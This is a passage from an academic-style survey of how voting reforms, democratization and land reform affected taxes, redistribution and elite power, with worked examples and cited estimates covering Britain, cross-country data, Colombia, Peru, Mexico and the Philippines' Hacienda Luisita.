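Meltzer and Richard's model includes only taxes and cash payments, but nineteenth-century towns also had to build sewers and water supplies. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, studied spending on such amenities in English and Welsh boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found a U-shaped relationship, with spending lower where a moderate share of people could vote than where very few could, and higher again where the vote was widespread. In a 2008 working paper covering 75 boroughs, Aidt and colleagues argued that this was because urban elites had been important in improving sanitation, while middle-class taxpayers were unwilling to pay for it.

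Suppose a town is considering a sewer, and its households would pay for it through a property tax:

| Households | Number | Value of the sewer to each | Tax for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 | £60 | £40 |
| Shopkeepers | 40 | £5 | £8 |
| Labourers | 100 | £6 | £2 |

A sewer that costs £920 is worth £1,400 to a town. If only the rich can vote, they approve it unanimously. If the shopkeepers can vote too, voters reject it by 40 to 10. When the labourers also gain the vote, it passes by 110 to 40. Extending the vote to shopkeepers cuts spending even though nobody has bribed or threatened anyone, and someone who studied only that extension would conclude that a wider franchise reduces spending.

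The shopkeepers in this example save money, but Aidt and colleagues suggest that the national reforms which enfranchised the middle class may have been "Pareto inferior" in the average borough, meaning that they left some people worse off and nobody better off. This is possible because disease also spreads to the people who voted against sewers. The claim rests on their theoretical model as well as the data, and is more speculative than the U shape. The U shape relies on three years of data, and boroughs with many voters may have differed from others in ways that also affected spending.

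These results matter for the study of elites because lower spending after a reform can look like capture by the old elite. A town council that cut its budget after poorer people gained the vote might be serving that elite, or it might be doing what its new voters asked for. To tell which, researchers need to know who gained the vote and what they wanted.

### The British Parliament after 1867

The Second Reform Act of 1867 nearly doubled the British electorate, mostly by giving the vote to unskilled urban workers. In *The political consequences of franchise extension*, Berlinski and Dewan (2011) compared constituencies where the Act added many voters with those where it added few. They found that elections became more competitive where the electorate grew most, and that the parties chose candidates differently. But they found no evidence that the new voters increased support for the Liberal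 Party, which many people had expected them to favour.

Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014), in *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, used the same approach to study who governed and found that the reform had no causal effect on the aristocracy's political role. The same kind of people kept holding office, but policy may still have changed, since aristocrats who needed working-class votes might have supported different laws. The method could also miss national effects. If both parties changed their programmes to attract workers, the change would affect every constituency, including those with few new voters.

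Several facts may explain why the aristocracy kept its position. The 1868 general election, the first under the new rules, was the last without a secret ballot, so landlords and employers could still find out how people voted. Members of Parliament were unpaid until 1911, so most workers could not afford to take a seat even if they could win one. Sanitation and poor relief were largely local, so Parliament was not the most obvious place to look for more spending on the poor.

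Even so, the Act seems to have reduced political violence. Rohner and Saia found this effect in *Ballot or Bullet* by comparing British cities where different numbers of people gained the vote. The finding fits Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier theory, in which an elite extends the vote to prevent a revolution.

An elite threatened by a protest movement can also increase spending before it extends the vote. Sweden, for example, adopted a national pension in 1913, several years before universal suffrage. In *Does Democratization Cause Redistribution?* (2021), Erik Bengtsson and Marc Morgan compare Sweden and Brazil and argue that democratization is neither necessary nor sufficient for redistribution, because undemocratic governments also introduced welfare reforms to win over protest movements. If a government makes these concessions before it extends the vote, spending may barely change afterwards,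 and a study comparing budgets just before and just after the reform would underestimate what the movement for the vote had achieved.

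## What cross-country statistics show about democracy, taxes and inequality

Bengtsson and Morgan's claim that democratization is neither necessary nor sufficient for redistribution rests on two countries. Other researchers have compared most of the world's countries, and their results depend heavily on the method they used. One group found hardly any difference in economic policy between democracies and dictatorships. Another found that countries collect noticeably more tax after they democratize, but could not establish that inequality falls.

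### Comparing a country with its own past

Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2004), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990. They found that democracies redistributed no differently from nondemocracies and did no less to favour their leaders economically, although voting theory had led them to expect both differences. Democracies did have fewer policies that limit competition for public office, such as censorship. Mulligan and Kevin Tsui later argued that de jure power differs little between the two kinds of regime, which would account for this pattern.

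A comparison between countries can hide a change within one of them. Suppose two democracies take 20 and 18 per cent of national income in tax, and two dictatorships take 24 and 15. The averages are 19 and 19.5, so democracy seems to make little difference. But if the second democracy was a dictatorship ten years ago and took 15 per cent then, while nothing changed in the other three countries, the only country that democratized raised its taxes by 3 percentage points. The averages hide this because one of the dictatorships taxes heavily, perhaps because it has oil.

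Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2015), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, therefore followed each country over time. They classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960, or from independence, to 2010, and then took an observation every five years. In simplified form, they estimated

taxes now = ρ × taxes five years ago + γ × (1 if the country was a democracy five years ago, 0 if not) + a constant for each country + a constant for each year.

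The constants remove lasting traits and worldwide trends. Countries that never changed regime, such as China and the United States, help to estimate the trends. Democracy's initial effect is γ, and ρ is the share of any change that carries over to the next observation. The long-run effect is γ/(1−ρ). If γ is 10 and ρ is 0.5, democracy adds 10 at first, then another 5, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20.

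### Which came first, and what counts as a democracy

The equation should include taxes or inequality five years earlier because they may have helped to bring democracy about. Suppose a slump pushes a country's Gini coefficient from 40 to 44. (The Gini is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it.) Protests follow, the dictator falls, and five years later the Gini is 41. If three quarters of such a rise normally fades within five years under any regime, the Gini would have fallen to 41 anyway, but leaving the earlier Gini out of the equation would make democracy appear to have lowered it by 3 points. Acemoglu and colleagues did find a temporary rise in inequality just before transitions, so this problem could affect real estimates.

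The equation cannot separate the effect of democracy from the effects of other changes that happen at the same time, such as an opening to trade. Acemoglu and colleagues say they are looking for robust correlations and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

Measuring democracy is a separate problem. The usual sources are Freedom House, an organization that rates countries as free, partly free or not free, and Polity, a numerical scale. Both contain errors, and a mistaken score that lasts one year looks like a transition followed by a reversal. Acemoglu and colleagues counted a country as democratic if Freedom House rated it at least partly free and its Polity score was positive, and used other sources where one of the two was missing. An earlier dataset counted only transitions that lasted. That rule removes some false transitions, but it also leaves out democracies that failed,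 and those that survived may have done so because their economies did well. The measure used by Acemoglu and colleagues includes failed democracies such as Argentina's, which lasted from 1973 to 1975 before democracy returned in 1983.

The estimated effect of democracy can also depend on when democracy is measured. In 1999 the economist Dani Rodrik reported that democracies pay higher manufacturing wages. He compared five-year averages of wages with five-year averages of democracy scores, so a country that democratized in 1964 counted as partly democratic even for its 1960 wages. In Acemoglu and colleagues' replication with his wage data, moving from the bottom to the top of the Polity scale was associated with wages about 19 per cent higher. When they used each country's score at the start of the period instead, the estimate fell to 8 per cent and was statistically indistinguishable from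 zero.

### Taxes rise, and inequality may or may not fall

These are Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimates from the equation with lagged outcomes. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | First effect of democracy | Long-run effect | Changes of regime in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | +11.7% (3.4) | +16.0% | 92 |
| Total government revenue as a share of GDP | +7.6% (2.4) | +11.6% | 92 |
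| Gini after taxes and transfers | −0.7 points (0.9) | −1.1 points | 47 |
| Gini before taxes and transfers | −1.5 points (0.9) | −3.0 points | 47 |

The 16 per cent rise is proportional, so a nondemocracy collecting 15.8 per cent of GDP in tax, the average in the data, would eventually collect about 18.3 per cent after becoming a democracy. Taxes did not move noticeably in the years before a transition and peaked about 15 years after it, as one would expect if elected governments gradually built up new taxes. The result held after controlling for war, unrest and education. Other estimates of the same equation mostly put the long-run effect between 15 and 26 per cent. When Acemoglu and colleagues dropped the 49 most influential observations, the initial effect shrank from 11.7 to 8.3 per cent but remained clearly above zero.

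These estimates are evidence against the strongest version of elite capture, in which landowners offset an entire reform, including its effect on taxes. They also explain most of the disagreement with Mulligan and colleagues, who compared countries with one another.

The evidence on inequality is much weaker. Democracy's estimated long-run effect on the after-tax Gini is a fall of 1.1 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 4 points to a rise of about 1.5. Governments measure income distribution less often and less consistently than tax revenue, and only about half as many regime changes have usable inequality data.

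A tax rise of this size would reduce inequality only slightly, even if all the money were redistributed. Suppose a new democracy raises an extra 2.5 per cent of GDP by taxing everyone at the same rate and pays it out equally, as in Meltzer and Richard's model. A Gini of 40 would fall only to 39. If all the money went to the poorer half of the population, it would fall to about 37.8. Either change would be well within the margin of error, so a finding of "no robust effect on inequality" does not show that the elite kept the money.

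Total tax revenue is also a poor guide to who gains. In *Government Redistribution and Development*, Fisher-Post and Gethin (2023) allocated all taxes and public spending to individuals in 151 countries between 1980 and 2019. Every country's system reduced inequality, but by very different amounts. Transfers accounted for about 90 per cent of that variation and taxes for the rest. To learn whether democracy redistributes, researchers therefore mostly need to know what new democracies spend money on.

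### Landed elites

If the fall in inequality is small, one possible reason is capture by a rich elite. Capture should be worst where the elite has the most to lose, so Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether the effect of democracy depended on how unequally a country's land was divided. At an average level of land inequality, democratization was associated with a slightly lower Gini, though not reliably. For Myanmar, which had the most unequal landholding of any nondemocracy in their data, their estimates imply that democratization would raise the after-tax Gini by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

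The result fits the theory of captured democracy, but it is based on at most 32 changes of regime, and countries with concentrated land differ from others in many ways. Land inequality only moderately reduced democracy's effect on tax revenue and did not change its effect on total government revenue. If landed elites raise inequality after democratization, they probably do so mostly outside the budget, for example through labour rules that keep wages low.

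### Constitutions written by the outgoing regime

Another possibility is that many democracies begin with rules that an autocracy chose. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) point out that dictators are not always good for the rich, because they may seize the property of an economic elite that has no reliable courts or parliament to protect it. The Shah of Iran, for instance, launched a land reform in 1963 that helped free him from the landed elite. The rich may therefore prefer democracy if they can put obstacles to redistribution in place before the first election.

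In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), which uses data going back to 1800, Albertus and Menaldo list the tools that outgoing regimes use, including the design of the electoral system, appointed legislators, federalism, legal immunity, the make-up of the constitutional court, and large majorities for amendments. Chile is one of their two detailed cases. The constitution that Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote in 1980 was still in force when elected civilians took office in 1990. Some senators were appointed. Each congressional district elected two members, and a coalition won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival, so a coalition that lost by 66 per cent to 34 still took half the seats. Chile abolished the appointed seats in 2005 and the two-member rule in 2015.

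Like a poll tax, such rules require little from the elite once they are in force. In the terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the constitution shrinks η, the advantage that democracy gives the citizens. The old elite keeps some of its de jure power, so the reform is incomplete from the start. If Albertus and Menaldo are right, the remedy is also different, because a new constitution could achieve a good deal even if the rich stay just as rich and well organized.

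Albertus and Menaldo studied a panel of countries from 1972 to 2008 and found that democracy went with more redistribution only if elites were politically weak during the transition, for example because of revolutionary pressure. Redistribution was also greater in democracies that replaced the outgoing elite's constitution with their own. The pattern held for three measures of redistribution.

A movement strong enough to replace a constitution is probably also strong enough to win higher social spending under the old one, so the new constitution might be a sign of a shift in de facto power and not the cause of the redistribution. Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this with instrumental variables, the method behind Logan's larger tax estimate, but this requires a factor that affects redistribution only through the change of regime, and such factors are hard to find. Acemoglu and colleagues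 found no robust evidence that constitutional provisions against redistribution weakened the effect of democracy. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because a country without such provisions can still have an electoral system like Chile's.

### Who wanted democracy

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels question whether the poor drive democratization, and argue that the main demand comes from newly rich groups, such as manufacturers and merchants, who have property but no say in government. These groups want a parliament that can stop an autocrat from taxing or seizing what they own. They argue that this is why income inequality, which tends to rise as such groups grow rich, makes democratization more likely, while land inequality makes it less likely.

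On this account, democracy can have a weak effect on inequality even without elite capture or a cleverly designed constitution, because the people who won the reform never wanted redistribution to the poor. They resemble the shopkeepers who vote against the sewer, except that they may also have led the campaign for the vote.

Some of Acemoglu and colleagues' results point in a similar direction. They tested Director's law, named after the economist Aaron Director, which holds that democracies take from both the rich and the poor to benefit the middle class. If so, democratization should raise inequality most where the poor were not far behind the middle class, because the poor then had more to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democratization raised tax revenue by more in such countries and also raised the Gini after taxes and transfers. It had no clear effect on the Gini before taxes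 and transfers, which suggests that government taxing and spending caused the increase. They present this as preliminary, and the middle class in their data is not quite the same group as Ansell and Samuels's rising rich.

Inequality can also rise because a reform succeeds. Apartheid kept Black South Africans out of skilled jobs. When those jobs opened, some Black South Africans could take them and others could not, so inequality among them grew. Overall inequality in South Africa also increased after 1990, and a researcher who looked only at the national Gini might well blame the old elite for the increase.

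### War and taxes on the rich

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage followed inheritance taxes in rich countries over two centuries. They found that top rates had little connection with the extension of the suffrage but rose sharply with wars of mass mobilization. In their explanation, conscripting the sons of the poor makes it easier to argue that fairness requires taxing the rich. In an earlier study of 13 countries from 1916 to 2000, they also found that universal suffrage had no effect on the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent.

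Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of war on tax revenue, but the two results hardly conflict. Their data start in 1960, and few wars since then have involved mobilization on the scale of 1914 or 1939. They also measured total revenue, which a government can raise without taxing the rich more, for example by taxing bread. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied ten Western countries from 1860 to 1938 and found that wider suffrage went with more revenue, but with lower direct taxes and higher indirect ones. Wider suffrage may therefore have enlarged the state, while war did more to raise taxes on the rich.

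The First World War complicates any such comparison because many countries extended the vote at its end. Countries that extended the vote without having fought, such as Sweden, are more informative than those that fought, but there are few of them.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Total revenue and a national Gini cannot distinguish between these explanations, since all of them are consistent with higher taxes and little change in inequality. It would be more useful to follow individual countries in which only one of the suspected causes changes. If capture is the main obstacle, redistribution should increase when the elite loses wealth or organization while the constitution stays the same. If inherited rules are the obstacle, redistribution should increase after a new constitution or electoral law that was not preceded by a surge in strikes, protests and left-wing votes.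 Chile's changes of 2005 and 2015 could help, though one country provides little evidence by itself.

Testing Ansell and Samuels's theory requires evidence on who campaigned for democracy and who received the new spending. Fisher-Post and Gethin's method could show who received the spending, because it assigns each tax and each service to people at different incomes. If a new democracy spends its extra revenue on universities and urban roads, rising groups are a more likely explanation than a landed elite. Acemoglu and colleagues found that secondary enrolment rose after democratization, which is suggestive because secondary schools matter most to families who can already afford to keep a teenager out of work. Other researchers disagree about whether primary schooling gains or loses.

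## What land records show about agrarian reform in Latin America

Land reform attacks de facto power more directly than giving farm workers the vote, which leaves the estate in the landowner's hands. Land gives owners money to buy influence and lets them threaten tenants with eviction. Until Chile made its ballot secret in 1958, for instance, landlords could largely control how their tenants voted. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, breaking up estates should lower both R, the landowner's gain from repression, and φ, the power he gets for each unit he spends.

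The political scientist Michael Albertus estimates that Latin American governments expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008, an area larger than Colombia (cited in Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022, *On the Political Economy of Land Reform*). But land reform takes years, and landowners can interfere at almost every step.

### How a land reform works, and how owners get around it

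The law must first define which land the government may take, usually by limiting the size of a holding. Officials next survey the estates, value them, take possession and compensate the owners. They then choose who gets the land, issue titles and, in many programmes, lend the new farmers money for seed and tools.

Elites can often block a reform most easily in the legislature. Peru's Congress passed an agrarian reform law in 1964, but landowners won so many changes to it that it was nearly useless, according to Albertus in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*. President Fernando Belaúnde's government distributed only 380,000 hectares under the law, to fewer than 15,000 peasants. Organized sugar workers on the northern coast also fought successfully to stay outside the reform.

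The constitution Bolivians approved in 2009 caps landholdings at 5,000 hectares, but *Land Reform Revisited* (International Affairs Review, 2009) describes the cap as covering only future holdings. An owner who already had 20,000 hectares could keep them unless the government showed that he had obtained them by fraud or that the land served no "social function".

Where a ceiling on landholdings covers existing estates, an owner can divide his land on paper. Suppose the limit is 150 hectares and a man owns 600. If he transfers 150 to his wife and 150 to each of his two children, nobody in the family is over the limit, and he can run the estate as before. Some laws take land that tenants farm, as the Philippine reform of 1972 did for rice and corn. A landlord then has a reason to evict his tenants before the surveyor arrives and hire them back as day labourers. A test such as "social function"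 depends on a local official's judgement, so an owner with friends in the land office may keep his land without dividing it or evicting anyone.

High valuations can limit a reform even if nobody breaks the law. A government with $100 million can buy 100,000 hectares at $1,000 each, but only 50,000 if an assessor friendly to landowners doubles the price. Owners can also delay a reform in court, and one who keeps his case open until the next election may face a government that no longer wants his land.

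Owners can still get land back after they lose it. A land office under their influence might register their relatives and foremen as landless farmers. A genuine recipient without a title can't easily borrow from a bank, so after a bad harvest he may have to borrow from his former landlord and repay the loan in land.

Agrarian reforms can fail to shift power in three ways, which land records can help tell apart. In evasion, landowners keep their land, so few hectares leave the large estates. In capture, the land goes to people who were already powerful, so large farms grow while the government hands out land. In substitution, the old owners lose their land, but the state keeps so much control over it that the state becomes the peasants' new patron. The large estates disappear, but the new holders lack full rights and depend on officials for land or credit.

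### Public land in Colombia

The Colombian state granted nearly 23 million hectares, a fifth of the country, in more than 565,000 plots between 1901 and 2012, according to *The Paradox of Land Reform, Inequality and Development in Colombia* (Faguet, Sánchez and Villaveces, 2017). Less than half of one per cent of this land came from large landowners, by confiscation or purchase. Nearly all of the rest was public land, which farmers could claim if they showed that they had already occupied it for some years.

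The reform left existing estates almost entirely alone, so their owners did not need to hide anything. In 2009 the Gini coefficient for land was still 0.86, and properties of more than 200 hectares held 42 per cent of private land.

Of the public land granted between 1961 and 2012, 36 per cent went in plots of over 500 hectares and less than 8 per cent in plots of under 20 hectares. This does not prove that elites captured the reform, because agricultural businesses could also receive land and poor soils may need larger farms.

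Faguet and colleagues tested for capture using data on about 1,100 municipalities from 1961 to 2010, although their main estimates cover only about 815. They asked whether distributing land had different effects where large estates (properties of 500 hectares or more) were already common in 1960. Because the government probably sent more land to poorer places, they could not simply compare municipalities that received much land with those that received little. Instead they calculated what each municipality would have received if the government had divided each year's national total in proportion to area. For example, if the government distributed 500,000 hectares in a year, a municipality with 0.2 per cent of the remaining land would count as receiving 1,000, whatever it actually received. They added up these amounts over the years and divided by population.

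On its own, land distribution reduced inequality and poverty. The poverty index runs from 0 to 100 and measures unmet basic needs, such as decent housing and clean water. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in distribution lowered the index by 5.6 points, but large estates cancelled about 59 per cent of this benefit. In the tenth of municipalities with the most land per person in large estates, they cancelled 136 per cent of it, so distributing land there increased poverty.

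Farm sizes give more direct evidence of capture. The table shows how distribution affected the amount of land per resident in farms of each size. The figures are in logarithms, so they are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

| Farm size | Effect of distribution without large estates | Added effect for each unit increase in large estates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hectares | +0.150 | −0.034 |
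| 3–10 hectares | +0.212 | −0.019 |
| 10–20 hectares | +0.164 | +0.017 |
| 20–200 hectares | +0.322 | +0.081 |
| 200–500 hectares | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Over 500 hectares | +0.025 | +0.105 |

Where there were no large estates, land distribution had no clear effect on land in farms of over 500 hectares. When the measure of large estates was one unit higher, this effect rose from 0.025 to 0.130, and the smallest farms gained nearly a quarter less. Small farms still gained in places with large estates, so elites captured only part of the benefits.

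These estimates do not show how the land got into large farms. Local officials may have granted it to large owners, peasants may have sold it to them, or armed groups may have driven the peasants off. Faguet and colleagues left violence out of their equations because land distribution might affect it, so displacement by armed groups could appear in their results as an effect of large estates. Their measure of distribution is highest in large, thinly populated municipalities, which may have developed differently for other reasons, although the equations control for area.

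In *The perversion of public land distribution by landed elites*, Faguet, Sanchez and Villaveces (2020) conclude that landed elites used patron-client ties to shape local policy in their favour. Land distribution otherwise raised turnout, made politics more competitive and increased public services. In the 2017 version, they also found that municipalities with more distribution spent a larger share of their budgets on agriculture, but that large estates reduced this effect. The spending figures do not follow municipalities over time, so they are weaker evidence than the figures on farm size.

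Large landowners do not always hinder local development. Faguet and colleagues cite research finding that in Cundinamarca, the department around Bogotá, municipalities with more unequal landholding in the nineteenth century are more developed today. Most politicians there were large landowners, who may have brought roads and schools to their own districts. The national results end in 2010, before the government promised more land to poor farmers in its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas.

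### Why dictators have redistributed more land

Land redistribution seems to be more common under dictatorship than democracy, although Meltzer and Richard's theory predicts more redistribution in democracies, where the poor can vote. Albertus (2015) found this pattern in data from around the world since 1900. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, Albertus (2015) argues that two conditions matter most. The rulers must have split from the landed elite, and few institutions, such as an independent legislature, must be able to block the reform. Pressure from the countryside also makes reform more likely.

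In Albertus's explanation, a dictator's most dangerous rivals are usually the officers or party members who put him in power. They worry that he will make a deal with the landowners, who can offer him money and support. If he takes the landowners' estates, he gives up that option, and his supporters can trust him more because he now depends on them. He can also use the land to win over peasants who might otherwise organize against him. By the same reasoning, a dictator whose own supporters are landowners should not carry out land reform. Albertus puts the Somoza family in Nicaragua and Augusto Pinochet in Chile in this group.

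Between 1935 and 2008, 12 of 18 Latin American countries had at least one dictator who carried out large seizures of land, natural resources or banks. The median leader on Albertus's list stayed in power for 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all dictators in the region. That fits his theory, but dictators who were already secure may also have been more able to expropriate. The list includes Pinochet and Guatemala's Carlos Castillo Armas, who gave land back to its former owners, so large expropriations do not always benefit the poor.

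This is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, which does not include a ruler who abolishes elections and then destroys the landowners. Their earlier work on democratization explicitly left out dictatorships that act against the rich.

### Peru after 1968

In 1961 the largest 1 per cent of Peruvian landowners held 80 per cent of private land. Indigenous families on many highland estates farmed a small plot in return for labour and were not free to leave. Landowners had considerable de facto power over the army. They collected money to bribe officers, helped to pay for the repression of uprisings and used their newspapers to turn the public against military rulers they disliked. As prime minister, Pedro Beltrán, who led the landowners' association, ordered the army's training centre to drop nonmilitary subjects.

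General Juan Velasco Alvarado took power in October 1968. His closest allies were colonels from provincial towns, most of them from poor families. The regime's reform decree of 1969 closed many of the gaps that landowners could have used:

- **Law.** Congress no longer had a chance to amend it.
- **Ceiling.** The government could take any holding above 150 hectares on the coast or above 15 to 55 in the highlands, and a holding of any size if the owner had broken labour laws. In 1975 it lowered the coastal limit to 50, so an owner who had split 600 hectares into four lots of 150 would have lost land after all.
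- **Valuation.** Owners received the value they had earlier declared for tax, so those who had understated it to save money now lost by it. Officials set the amount after the expropriation, which presumably made it harder to hold up a transfer by arguing about the price.
- **Courts.** Judges could not hear appeals against expropriation until 1974. They later decided 80 per cent of 501 such cases against the person who brought them.
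- **Local officials.** Inspectors reported to the capital, and the government published every expropriation decree in national newspapers.

By 1980 Peru's military government had taken about 15,000 properties with more than 8 million hectares, or 45 per cent of all agricultural land, about twenty times as much as President Belaúnde had distributed. The two reforms were only a few years apart and faced the same landowners, although peasant land invasions and a guerrilla war had also made officers more willing to act. Albertus cites Enrique Mayer's estimate that compensation came to about 10 per cent of the land's 1967 market value. Almost three quarters of the compensation was in government bonds, which inflation later made nearly worthless.

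Albertus compared expropriations in Peru's 23 departments from 1969 to 1980 to find out whom the army was targeting. Departments one standard deviation above the average in land inequality lost about 600 more properties, or roughly 315,000 hectares, than departments one standard deviation below it. The army did not take more in departments with more Indigenous or sharecropped land, and there was only weak evidence that it took more where guerrillas had fought in 1965. This pattern fits an attack on large landowners better than an attempt to help the poorest or calm rebellious areas. However, any law with a size limit takes more land where there are more large estates, whatever the government's motive, so the evidence for the motive comes mostly from the army's history with the landowners.

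By 1979 more than 400,000 families belonged to about 1,800 new farming units, mostly cooperatives, which averaged over 5,000 hectares. Most of the land went to people who had worked on the old estates, and the reform left out landless workers and many Indigenous communities. Many peasants did not want cooperatives, but the government could use them to monitor production and to weaken politically active members by putting technicians in positions of power. The government also pressed beneficiaries to join a national organization meant to defend the reform. Meanwhile the army doubled in size and its budget grew more than fivefold.

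Peru is therefore a case of substitution, but the state's control over the peasants was far from complete. A rival peasant confederation at times grew faster than the official one, and both later joined strikes against the government's farm policies. Anna Cant argues in *Land without Masters* that the military government significantly expanded peasants' rights as citizens and their role in politics. Albertus thinks the reform also made later elections fairer, because landlords could no longer control rural votes. He also thinks it made wealthy Peruvians more willing to accept democracy, since a dictator had harmed them more than an elected government had. The poorest communities, which had gained least from the reform, also suffered from the Shining Path insurgency, which was most active in regions such as Ayacucho, where the reform had been less thorough.

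### Mexico, and land without full ownership

After the revolution of 1910, Mexico's land reform gave villages communal holdings called *ejidos*. Members could farm the land, but until 1992 they could not legally sell it or use it as security for a loan. In *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2016) followed Mexican states from 1917 to 1992 and found that the government distributed more land in election years and where the threat of rural unrest was greater. The PRI, which governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century, lost support more slowly in states that received more land.

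The last finding does not by itself show that land bought votes, because the PRI might have sent more land to states where it was already more secure. The election-year pattern is harder to explain in any other way, because farmers' need for land does not follow the electoral calendar.

According to *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, the restrictions on communal land left peasants dependent on the regime. Suppose a family needs money for seed. A bank won't lend to them because it could not take the land if they failed to repay. If the only other lender is a government office, an official can delay the loan when the village supports the opposition, putting much the same pressure on the family as the landlord once could.

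The government also gained from land it promised but never delivered. Sellars (2026) asks why the authorities kept promising land and how they got away with not following through. Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier theory implies that citizens would not trust such promises. One possible answer is that villages still waiting for land had reason not to offend the officials who could grant it.

Incomplete ownership is common well beyond Mexico. Albertus (2021), in *Property without Rights*, reports that major land reforms have affected more than a billion people in over a third of the world's countries in the last century, but governments have rarely given beneficiaries full property rights. He argues that authoritarian governments withhold these rights deliberately.

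A more favourable explanation for a ban on sales is that it stops the old landowners from buying land back from poor farmers. The Colombian results make this a reasonable worry, since land there ended up in larger farms where large owners were already strong. But this aim does not explain why a government would hand out more land before elections or keep control of a cooperative's management. A government that only wanted to keep land from returning to large owners could forbid sales to anyone above a size limit and still give each family a registered plot and credit that did not depend on its vote.

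## Land reform and term limits in the Philippines

In Peru, army officers who had closed Congress imposed land reform by decree. The Philippines instead used elected institutions to try to reduce the power of its leading families, many of which held both land and political office. After Ferdinand Marcos's dictatorship fell in 1986, the 1987 constitution limited how long a politician could hold the same post, and a 1988 law limited how much farmland anyone could own.

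The new president, Corazon Aquino, came from a landowning family, the Cojuangcos, who owned a sugar estate of about 6,400 hectares called Hacienda Luisita. She could legislate by decree until the new Congress met in July 1987, and she used that power to announce a land reform. But she left Congress, where landowning families were strong, to decide how much land an owner could keep.

### What the land law let owners keep

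The Comprehensive Agrarian Reform Law covered all farmland, regardless of the crop or who worked it, whereas Marcos's 1972 reform had covered only rice and corn land. Owners could keep no more than five hectares (Supreme Court E-Library, 1988), and each child who was at least 15 and farmed or managed the land could receive another three.

A couple with 25 hectares and four qualifying children could keep 17 hectares and would lose 8. If they had 600 hectares, they could still keep only 17 and would lose 583. The largest owners therefore had by far the most to gain from getting around the law, and there were two ways to do so under its provisions.

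The first was the stock distribution option, which let a company give its farmworkers shares instead of land. The workers' percentage of the shares had to match the farmland's percentage of the company's assets. If the farmland was worth 100 million pesos and the other assets were worth 200 million, the workers got a third of the shares, and the family that owned the rest could still outvote them. If the family put more buildings or machinery into the company before the valuation, the workers got a smaller percentage.

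The second was the voluntary land transfer, in which the owner and the farmers agreed on a sale directly. This could be quicker than expropriation when both sides were honest. But an owner could name his relatives or employees as the buyers and keep running the farm, much as landowners in Latin America divided estates on paper.

In 2009 Congress extended the programme to 2014 and closed both routes for land not yet acquired, 21 years after opening them. Recipients had to pay for their land over 30 years, and many had fallen behind. A 2023 law cancelled about 57.6 billion pesos owed by some 610,000 farmers, or roughly 94,000 pesos each. That removes a debt that officials could have used as a threat, but it does little for farmers who had already given up their plots.

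### Hacienda Luisita

The Cojuangcos bought the estate from a Spanish company in the late 1950s, with help from the central bank and a loan from a state pension fund. As a condition of the loan, they had to sell land at cost to the tenants, if there were any. They did not, and Marcos's government sued. A court ordered the family to surrender the land in 1985, but the family appealed. In 1988, with Aquino in office, the government withdrew its case, and the appeal court dismissed it on the understanding that the family would seek approval for a stock distribution plan.

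In 1989 the family's company moved about 4,900 hectares into a new corporation, Hacienda Luisita Inc. Farmland made up 33.3 per cent of the corporation's assets, so the workers were to get a third of the shares. More than nine in ten of those who voted accepted the plan. But the corporation spread the shares over 30 years and allotted them by days worked, so workers who got fewer shifts got fewer shares. Hiring new workers reduced the portion left for the original ones.

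The corporation later got permission to convert 500 hectares to other uses, and in 2003 workers petitioned to cancel the plan. A strike began in November 2004, and at least seven people died when police and soldiers moved against the picket line. The Presidential Agrarian Reform Council cancelled the plan in December 2005, a few months after Aquino had called on President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo to resign. The timing fits Albertus's argument that land reform becomes more likely when rulers split from the landed elite, though the workers' petition was already two years old. The corporation went to the Supreme Court, which suspended the cancellation in 2006.

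In July 2011 the Court upheld the cancellation but let the 6,296 original workers choose between land and shares. In November it removed the choice and ordered the corporation to hand over the land, reasoning that workers with a minority of the shares could never control the company. Aghion and Tirole would call this a gap between formal and real authority. In April 2012 the Court confirmed the order and based the compensation on 1989 values, not the higher, later values the family wanted.

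Corazon Aquino's son, Benigno Aquino III, was president in 2011 and 2012, when the family lost the case. This is good evidence that the courts could act against a powerful family. But the family had kept the estate for 23 years after the law that was meant to divide it.

In 2013 the government distributed about 4,100 hectares by lottery to some 6,200 people. Each got about two thirds of a hectare, which is very little for growing sugar. Farmers' groups have since reported that many recipients lacked money for seed and fertilizer and leased their plots to better-off planters. These recipients hold the title but do not run the farms. It is uncertain how much of this land outsiders now control.

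### Official totals and farm productivity

The Department of Agrarian Reform reports that it has distributed nearly 5 million hectares to nearly 3 million farmers since 1972. Critics accept that titles changed hands but question whether control of the land did. James Putzel's *A Captive Land* (1992) traced the weaknesses of the agrarian reform law to landowners' strength in Congress. Saturnino Borras's *Pro-Poor Land Reform* (2007) argued that the official figures include transfers that did not shift power, such as sales to relatives. It also argued that critics overlook real gains on public land, where private landlords had often controlled the farmers even though the land was officially public.

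Suppose an official total of 100 hectares consists of 60 that went to tenants, 25 that an owner sold to his nephews and 15 that workers hold only as shares. Critics would count only the 60 that went to tenants. No register records which buyers are nephews acting for their uncle, so a national estimate depends on how far a researcher generalizes from the investigated villages.

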